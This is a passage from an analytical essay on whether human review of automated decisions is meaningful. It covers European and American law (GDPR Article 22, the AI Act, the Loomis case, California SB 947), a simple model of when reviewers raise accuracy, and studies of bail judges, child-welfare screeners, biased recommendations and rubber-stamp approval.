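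Within weeks, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had let the employment service use the program because its counsellors made the final decision. The higher court set that judgment aside because the case depended on how far the estimate in fact determined what the counsellors did.

Mike concludes from the case law that an intermediate output can be an automated decision if it "materially" shapes later outcomes. That is broader than the Court of Justice's test, under which the later decision must draw strongly on the output. A credit score that prompts a loan officer to ask for another payslip might materially shape her view without her drawing strongly on it. If every useful score counted as a decision, organisations could hardly use software to advise their staff without meeting the conditions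 for full automation.

### When an effect is significant

Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data-protection authorities, treat the denial of a social benefit as a legal effect, so the decision to refuse the warehouse worker a benefit clearly qualifies. For other effects, the relevant factors under the guidelines are whether a decision could significantly alter someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

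A decision can be significant even when little money is at stake. In a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost ten euros a month. The dispute before the Court of Justice was about what explanation the customer should receive, so the ruling does not establish that every refused phone contract is significant. But a failed credit check, unlike a single lost contract, can also affect the customer's dealings with the next company.

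Mike draws a similar distinction for platforms that allocate work. In his view, a platform crosses the threshold when it flags, downranks or penalises someone, because this changes their position in the system and their access to later opportunities, but not when it fails to select them for one transaction. A driver loses one fare when a taxi app sends a ride to someone closer, but if the app marks him as a probable fraudster, he may get worse rides for months without knowing why.

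This distinction is sensible, but small decisions add up. One missed fare gives a driver little to complain about, but he may be unable to pay his rent if he misses every profitable fare for a month. Mike therefore proposes that Article 22 should apply to a series of automated steps as a whole if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or access to services is significant. To use this argument, a driver would need records of rides the app never offered him, which normally only the company has.

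### What makes human involvement meaningful

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The Working Party's guidelines require more than token oversight. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. This is a fairly demanding test for the benefits agency.

The reviewer must have the authority to depart from the program's output. He fails the test if the software won't let him enter a different result, or if only his manager can approve one. He also needs the file, including the letter from the warehouse worker's employer, and some idea of what the score measures, because the score alone gives him no basis for disagreeing with it. He must use this authority and information rather than rubber-stamp the output.

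Mike finds much the same test in national decisions. In his summary, human review is only nominal if the reviewers lack either the authority to depart from the system's output or criteria for interpreting it. For example, a reviewer who learns that a claimant scored 31 out of 100 can't tell whether her file contradicts the score unless he knows what leads to a score of 31.

Courts in Amsterdam examined this question in disputes between drivers and the ride companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. In 2021 a district court accepted Uber's claim that members of a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than purely symbolic. The employees had not spoken to the drivers, and Uber had not made clear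 what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. In the Ola case, the appeal court treated the company's fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions that Ola had to explain.

Uber lost on this point because it could not prove what its reviewers had done. Placing the burden of proof on the company is useful because a dismissed driver cannot see the reviewer's screen and so could not prove that the review was inadequate. It also gives companies a reason to record which documents a reviewer opened and why they agreed with the program. However, software can log how long a file was on the screen but not whether the reviewer thought about it.

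The court's remark about speaking to the drivers goes further than the Working Party's guidelines, which don't require a conversation. A reviewer can consider all the data in a file without hearing from the person it concerns. But if the fraud signal was a driver's odd route, the driver may be the only one who knows that a road was closed.

### Explanations that a person can use

People need to understand an automated decision to contest it effectively. The GDPR gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the Dun & Bradstreet case in February 2025, the Court of Justice explained that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Providing a complex formula is not enough. Telling people how much different data would have changed their result might be acceptable.

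For the warehouse worker, such an explanation could be that the program would have granted her claim if she had not worked for eleven weeks last spring. She could then point to her employer's letter. She would not have learned that the eleven weeks were the problem from a list of the data in her file, such as her age, diagnosis and work history.

Sweden's data-protection authority applied a similar standard in 2022 when it fined the payment company Klarna. As Mike describes the case, Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used for credit decisions but did not identify the circumstances that always led to a refusal.

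A company cannot use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. If it claims that explaining a decision would reveal one, a court or data-protection authority has to balance the competing interests. Mike adds that even a lawful partial disclosure may not give someone enough detail to find an error or a bias. He also reports critics' objection that popular explanation methods, which estimate how a complex model behaves near one person's data, can leave out logic that mattered. A claimant could then spend her appeal contesting a reason that was not the real one.

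National courts disagree about whether people have a right to information explaining a decision only where Article 22 applies, according to a survey of case law by Metikoš and Ausloos that Mike summarises. If the right is limited in this way, an agency that adds a meaningful reviewer may no longer owe the claimant an explanation of the score. The reviewer could still rely on that score to some extent, and the claimant would know less about it than if no human had been involved.

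### The dispute over recasting Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it presented as simplification. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if the organisation could have reached the decision another way.

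The second change may matter more than it seems to, because the Working Party had not considered automation "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive alternative existed. A bank whose staff could assess loan applications in reasonable time might fail that test. Under the proposal, having those staff would no longer count against the bank.

*Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from the European digital-rights network EDRi, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. This is a prediction, and the safeguards for contracts would remain, but they apply after the decision and a rejected applicant has to ask for them.

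The EU's data-protection authorities objected more mildly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion in February 2026. In its news release on the opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB listed automated decisions among the changes that need fine-tuning and asked for clarification to make them "meaningful and legally sound". According to Addleshaw Goddard, the two bodies wanted in the opinion to keep the prohibition in principle and to clarify when automation is necessary for a contract.

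The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved in a similar direction. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from an early Council text. The German article *Datenschutz-Reform* reported that the Council wanted to delete the proposal to permit fully automated decisions under certain conditions. In April the Council's presidency confirmed in an explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that its compromise kept a prohibition with limited exemptions.

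But the compromise kept most of the Commission's idea about contracts in a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law. Under the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an organisation may automate a decision for a contract even if a human could make it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one. A bank would therefore not have to consider whether using a loan officer would be less intrusive.

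The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describe the position's main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. That may mean the Council stayed close to its spring compromise, but the evidence is weak because summaries can omit provisions of a legal text. White reported on 22 October that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and final negotiations could not start until it had. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form.

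Britain has already made a change much like the one the Commission wanted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR and generally permits solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also writes the anti-token rule into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision and allows a minister to make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

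### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs how companies build a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in a particular decision. Providers must design high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under a separate article, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

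Article 14 mostly requires that a human be able to act. It does not generally require a human to approve each result, so an agency could comply by having a supervisor on the loop who intervenes in a few cases. But for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database, the Act bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Exceptions apply in areas such as policing and border control.

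These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of its omnibus package, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefits claimant has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

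### Sentencing and dismissal in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so its rules come from particular courts and states. In the best-known case, Wisconsin police connected Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges and was sentenced to six years in prison. The judge mentioned that a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. The company treated its method as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy. He also argued that using it meant he was judged as a member of a group instead of as an individual.

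Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. Judges could consider a COMPAS score, but they could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it could not be the determining factor. They also had to name other factors that independently supported the sentence they imposed. The court required reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including that the scores rest on group data and that some studies had raised questions about how minority offenders were scored.

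The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That claim would have been hard to disprove, since the other factors in a criminal case often support more than one sentence, and if it was true, it is hard to see what the score contributed. The French rule of 1978 avoided this difficulty by barring courts from using such profiles as a basis for their decisions. Article 22 would not have helped Loomis even in Europe, where a separate directive covers criminal justice. That directive also restricts solely automated decisions, but the restriction would not have applied to Loomis because a judge sentenced him.

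From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer "primarily relies" on one, a human must corroborate the output. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer for slow work. To corroborate this in the ordinary sense of the word, a manager would need evidence other than the recommendation itself, such as the shift records or a conversation with the packer's supervisor, who might know that the conveyor had broken down.

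Both American rules thus require grounds that do not come from the machine. This is easier to check than whether a reviewer really thought about a case, because the grounds can go into a written decision that the affected person can dispute. The California rule also explicitly covers decisions in which a human takes part but relies mainly on the machine's output, which the Court of Justice had to fit under the word "solely" in SCHUFA. A Wisconsin judge may not let the score determine the sentence, while a California employer may rely primarily on a system if someone corroborates its output.

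### What the tests leave undefined

None of these rules defines how much reliance is too much. Article 22 applies when lenders "draw strongly" on a score, and an employer who "primarily relies" on a system needs corroboration, but both phrases are matters of degree. The rate at which reviewers agree with the program can't set the limit, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. Of the benefits agency's 4,000 draft refusals, 3,600 are correct, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would sign 90 percent of them. A careless reviewer could reach the same figure by overturning 400 refusals at random and signing the rest.

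The statutes and rulings described here also set no minimum time for human review, so it is unclear whether a five-minute review like the one planned in Nevada could count as considering all the relevant data.

Authority to depart from the automated result raises a different problem where the law leaves no room for judgment. A clerk who rejects a pension claim because the applicant is a year too young can only correct a wrong date of birth, and perhaps that is all the authority he needs. If so, "meaningful involvement" requires very little of him. In a disability claim, the same phrase might require a reviewer to weigh medical evidence. The general definitions do not distinguish between the two tasks.

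The law is equally unclear about what a reviewer must do once a person obtains human intervention. The reviewer could start again from the evidence or check only whether the program processed the file correctly. In the warehouse worker's case, checking only the processing would probably confirm the refusal, because the program correctly recorded that she had worked for eleven weeks. Article 22 lets people express their point of view when an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, but it does not expressly require the reviewer to respond to it.

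## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The legal tests for meaningful involvement assume that a reviewer with enough information and authority will correct the machine's mistakes. This is also the most common argument for keeping a human in the loop. But reviewers can also reverse correct decisions, so review improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

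### When review raises accuracy

Suppose that a machine answers yes or no and that a share *a* of its answers are right. A reviewer reverses a share *c* of the wrong answers and a share *w* of the right ones. As there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always makes it right, and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. The reviewer therefore repairs *c*(1 − *a*) of all decisions and spoils *wa* of them:

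accuracy after review = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*

Review raises accuracy only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled decisions, that is, if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *wa*. Dividing both sides by *w*(1 − *a*) gives the condition

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. The right side, the break-even ratio, is the number of right answers the machine gives for each wrong one.

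Suppose the benefits agency's program decides 9,000 of its 10,000 claims correctly and 1,000 incorrectly. Reviewers check all of them and reverse 30 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones. They have some ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones, since they are six times as likely to reverse a wrong one. But they correct 300 wrong decisions and reverse 450 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 percent. Because right decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, the reviewers would improve accuracy only if they were more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

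The condition is met exactly when more than half of all overrides are correct. In the example, only 300 of the 750 overrides (40 percent) are correct. An agency can check whether it meets the condition by re-examining a sample of its overrides, without first estimating how accurate the program is.

The break-even ratio rises steeply as machines improve:

| Machine's accuracy | Break-even ratio | Share of right answers at which review breaks even, if reviewers reverse 30% of wrong ones |
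|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30% |
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

If a program is right 99 percent of the time, reviewers who reverse 5 percent of its right answers spoil 495 decisions out of 10,000. The program makes only 100 mistakes, so these reviewers would lower accuracy even if they caught every one. Reviewers would probably behave differently with a better program, though. They might learn to override it less often, but its remaining mistakes might also be harder to spot.

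Michigan's unemployment system shows the opposite situation. If 93 percent of its unreviewed fraud findings were wrong, as an audit found, the break-even ratio was below 0.1, and reviewers who decided each case by coin toss would have made fewer errors than the system. The case for a human reviewer is therefore strongest when the machine is often wrong, though the agency should then also question why it is using the machine.

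Reviewers who ignore the program and decide every claim afresh replace its accuracy with their own, so they help only if they are better at the job than the program is. Less accurate reviewers can still help, but they have to choose the right cases to override. (The formula is slightly too generous where there are more than two possible answers. A reviewer who corrects the amount of a benefit may replace one wrong figure with another.)

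### When one mistake is worse than another

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. For a disability benefit this seems wrong, because a wrongful refusal can leave a sick person without an income, whereas a wrongful grant costs the agency money. Suppose that a wrongful refusal is *k* times as bad as a wrongful grant, and that reviewers check only refusals. Every repair then removes a wrongful refusal and every spoiled decision creates a wrongful grant, so review does more good than harm if

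*k* × *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

where *a* is now the share of refusals that are right. In the agency's case this is again 90 percent, because 3,600 of its 4,000 refusals are correct. The same reviewers would grant the benefit to 120 people whom the program wrongly refused and to 180 who don't qualify. Accuracy falls, but the review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Many people would accept that for someone with multiple sclerosis.

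The same weighting counts against reviewing the grants. If 600 of the program's 6,000 grants are wrong, these reviewers would withdraw 180 of them, but they would also refuse 270 people who qualify. Checking all 10,000 decisions would raise wrongful refusals from 400 to 550, so an agency that wants to protect sick people can't assume that more review will always help them.

### Too much trust and too little

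Automation bias lowers *c*, because reviewers approve wrong outputs that the file should have led them to question. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that researchers distinguish, with examples from aviation and medicine. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when pilots rely on automated cues and stop looking for other information. In an error of commission, they act on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient does not need.

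The opposite failure is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. People often stop using a machine's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Some knowingly give up accuracy for some control over the result. Distrust raises *w*, and it may also raise *c*, since reviewers who override more often will override more of the machine's mistakes, if only by chance.

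Distrust can do more damage to accuracy than deference. Reviewers who approve everything leave the program's accuracy at 90 percent, so the agency wastes their salaries but makes no additional mistakes. Reviewers who override too freely can push accuracy well below that. Simply warning reviewers against automation bias is therefore risky. If a warning made the agency's reviewers reverse 40 percent of wrong decisions instead of 30, and 7 percent of right ones instead of 5, they would catch 100 more mistakes but make 180 more of their own.

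De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task influences whether people more often trust the machine too much or too little. Studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where a human could in principle discover the truth, while studies of distrust mostly concern predictions about people, such as students' grades. Even an excellent forecaster often gets such predictions wrong, and so has many chances to lose the user's trust. Complex tasks and time pressure also encourage people to rely on the machine too much, while having to answer for the decision makes them rely on it less.

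Reviewers sometimes agree with a machine for reasons other than automation bias. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, apparently in part because judges risked less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it.

### Experiments on people and machines together

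*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared how well people, a machine, and the two together performed the same task. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the machine's output, as a human in the loop does. On average, people with a machine did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the machine alone, whichever performed better.

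The results depended on whether people or the machine did better alone. In experiments where people did better, the combination outperformed both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the machine did better, adding a human made its results worse by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the machine alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the machine 69 percent. The participants must therefore have rejected at least 5 percent of the machine's right answers, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. When participants classified images of birds, the machine alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and people with the machine 90 percent,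 so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the machine's mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on themselves. This hypothesis would explain both results. If it is correct, it is bad for human review, because organisations mostly buy machines for tasks they expect the machines to do well.

Few of these experiments involved generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis, and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of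 the person and the AI working separately.

A nearly separate set of studies gave a very similar answer, which is reassuring. The new analysis is less secure than the old one in one respect, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Results also vary widely between experiments in both analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular agency. Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" is a stricter test than an agency needs if it already uses a program and wants to know whether to add a reviewer. Where people outperform the program, the combination can do worse than people alone and still do better than the program alone.

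The two analyses also differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence reports from the machine made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although this was an exploratory comparison between studies that may have differed in other ways. Even if the effect is real, it does not show that explanations help people catch errors, because a persuasive explanation can improve people's results just by making them agree more often with a machine that is usually right.

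### Judges who override risk scores

Courts provide better evidence than laboratories about how experienced officials treat real defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

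It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good, for two reasons. First, a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Second, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, which meant that strict and lenient judges faced similar defendants, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the judges who released more people.

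Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These better judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and were no more experienced, though far fewer of them had previously worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They became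 more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

The study measures judges only by how much misconduct occurs at a given release rate. This standard is fair there because the law in that city required judges to pursue roughly this aim and no other. It would not be fair for sentencing, where a judge may legitimately care about more than future crime. The judges in the study generally decided from a written report before a hearing that typically lasted less than five minutes, so the result may not hold for judges who question the defendant.

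Evidence from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to human reviewers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit was given a risk assessment in a random half of cases. The judge disagreed with its recommendation in about 30 percent of cases, agreed with it only 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, and made about as many mistakes either way. The researchers estimated that the assessment alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

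These two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as the judge did, whereas the Wisconsin trial tested the recommendations as the county had set them up. In the cases where the judge did not see the assessment, it recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25 percent. Some of the assessment's poor performance may therefore come from a strict cut-off rather than bad predictions. A county could fix this by moving the cut-off, without involving a judge in every case.

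The comparison also depends on how bad each mistake is. The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analysed 1,891 cases and found the judge clearly preferable to the assessment alone if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed a court date. For new violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35, so the judge was preferable even if releasing someone who then committed a violent crime was nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better. The threshold may be lower for violent crime partly because only 5 percent of the cases led to a new violent charge, so a harsh rule catches few violent offenders for each person it burdens needlessly.

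Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the assessment's inputs to a large language model, Llama 3, and asked it to act as the judge. Its decisions were harsher and less accurate than the real judge's. But this result is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model that could read the whole case file.

The trial's data were interim and covered about 40 percent of the enrolled cases, but its finding that the assessment changed little fits other research. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of studies on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly ignore a score, automation bias is not their main problem, but the score can't improve their decisions either.

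Some overrides may do good even if the machine made no mistake. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers who could override the level of supervision an algorithm recommended. When officers chose stricter supervision, reoffending fell. The officers may have judged better than the algorithm, but stricter supervision might also have reduced reoffending among people whose risk the algorithm had assessed correctly.

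### Screeners with a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from a fault in software used by the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of later serious events, such as the child's removal from home. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated.

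The fault sometimes fed the program wrong information, such as a zero where a family had a record, so the score on the screen differed from the one that correct data would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores to see how workers had responded to those that were too high or too low.

The workers were especially good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. The results suggest they were right to investigate, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

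They did less well with scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66 percent of all the reports that the program flagged as highest-risk, and still investigated 57 percent of those it had flagged by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain this, as may the fact that needlessly investigating a family is a less frightening mistake than leaving a child in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success mainly to the information they had. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the program had misread them. They had also learned to assess reports before the program existed. A later recruit who had always worked with scores might not have done as well.

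This finding is limited because the researchers identified mistakes by comparing the displayed score with the score the program should have produced. They showed that people can notice when a program has received bad data, a valuable safeguard because such faults are common, but not that people can tell when a program with good data has made a bad prediction. Most of the bail judges failed at that second task.

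### Discriminatory recommendations

Lawmakers often hope that human reviewers will stop machines from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this in an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers first measured the effort and trustworthiness of 500 people in a laboratory and trained two programs on the results. They built one purely for accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans. They designed the other to be fair with respect to gender and nationality. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from one of the programs or with none.

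In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants followed 55 percent of a program's recommendations, whether the program was discriminatory or fair. The discriminatory program shifted their choices against women and Italians. The fair program reduced gender bias in their choices, but participants also overrode it in ways that matched their own prejudices.

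These professionals followed 55 percent of the advice they received, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but they did not reject the discriminatory program's advice more often than the other program's. If reviewers reverse wrong and right answers at the same rate, the ratio of those rates is 1, and they can improve only a machine that is wrong more than half the time. This applies only loosely to the experiment, which compared two programs rather than right and wrong recommendations from the same program.

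People reviewing advice from large language models seem to have the same difficulty. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated these recommendations to control the amount of bias. According to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a software vendor's summary of the study, the 528 participants reproduced the bias almost perfectly. That wording may overstate the effect, but its direction matches the European result.

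If four candidates are equally good, no single recommendation to interview three of them is clearly wrong, and nothing in their files contradicts it. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many recommendations and notices which kinds of candidates are repeatedly left out. A reviewer who sees one file at a time lacks the information to notice this, however carefully they read. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the outcomes of human and machine decisions together, and auditing reviewers' overrides as well as the program.

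In interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests before fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. If an employer has never said what counts as a mistake, its reviewers can't be expected to agree on which recommendations to correct.

### Information the machine lacks

In these studies, human review worked best when the human had information the machine lacked. The call workers had the correct records, and the best bail judges made good use of facts that the algorithm left out. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists, whose decisions improved with algorithmic predictions only when they also received contextual information about the patient.

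In the warehouse worker's case, the employer's letter is information of this kind if the program counts only the weeks she worked. A reviewer who reads it learns why she stopped working, which is enough for this claim even if the reviewer is no better than the program at weighing the other evidence.

But extra information does not guarantee a better decision. Most of the bail judges also had access to facts the algorithm did not use, and they made worse decisions because they gave weight to the wrong ones. For example, an out-of-state address influenced the weaker judges much more than it should have. A reviewer at the benefits agency might likewise read a claimant's file, notice a photograph of her at a wedding, and conclude that she is well enough to work.

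A reviewer is also less likely to catch mistakes that humans and the machine share. The agency's program compares new claims with past ones. If caseworkers used to treat any recent job as proof that a claimant was fit to work, the program will have learned this from their decisions, and a reviewer trained by the same caseworkers may see nothing wrong with the result.

Human reviewers' advantage will shrink as programs use more of the file. Nevada has planned to use software that drafts rulings from transcripts and documents, and such software could take the employer's letter into account. If it reads the letter correctly, a reviewer who only rereads the same documents has no extra information and can help only by interpreting them better. To learn something new, the reviewer would have to call the claimant or her employer, which is hard to do in five minutes.

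## Approval without real review, and who is then responsible

Unlike the bail judges and hotline workers, who considered the cases in front of them, people in some other organisations approve the machine's results without reviewing them. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this quasi-automation, meaning that a human is included only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated system.

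Wagner treats quasi-automation as a matter of degree and gives seven criteria for recognising it. Five concern working conditions: how much time reviewers have, how well qualified they are, what support they get with distressing work, whether they see all the relevant information, and whether the system serves them or they have to adapt to it. He also asks how much legal liability reviewers carry, because those who carry a lot may be there mainly to take the blame. Finally, reviewers should have the authority to change a result and use it regularly. How often they do so can mislead an agency that relies on it alone, since even a careful reviewer will rarely change the results of an accurate program.

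### How reviewers stop deciding

The simplest cause of approval without real review is caseload. A reviewer at the benefits agency who works 1,600 hours a year can spend 24 minutes on each of its 4,000 annual refusals. If the agency takes over nine more regions of the same size without hiring anyone, he has less than two and a half minutes for each. He can no longer read most of the files, even though nobody has told him to stop. Wagner describes workers in the Philippines who moderated internet posts for a few dollars an hour and dealt with thousands of cases a day.

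Sometimes the situation itself limits the time for each case. Wagner cites an estimate that a European border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. In a partly self-driving car, the driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in most emergencies. Hiring more border guards could give each one more time per traveller, but extra staff would not give the driver more time.

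Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to judge a case properly if he lacks information, for example if his screen shows only a score. He may also never see some cases. According to Wagner, a program at Facebook decided which complaints reached a human, partly by counting how many users had complained about the same post. However carefully the moderators judged the posts they saw, they had no influence over the rest.

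Reviewers can also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. Wagner's example is a police officer who receives a program's prediction that an airline passenger is probably a criminal. The officer is allowed to ignore it. But the police also use searches to test the program, and a search that finds nothing is as useful for that as one that finds drugs. Wagner therefore thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would skip a search. He relies partly on conversations with people who know these systems, so his evidence on how officers behave is thin.

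Some employers penalise staff for disagreeing with a program. The American insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose program predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours, so an employee who thought a patient needed two more days would have had good reason not to say so.

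The slowest cause is loss of skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who only monitor an automatic system lose practice at the task they must take over when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of this among doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has signed drafts for ten years might have the time, the file and the authority to assess a claim, and still not know how.

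These causes need different remedies. Training reviewers to resist automation bias, for example, won't help if they risk discipline for disagreeing with the program.

### Cigna's batch denials

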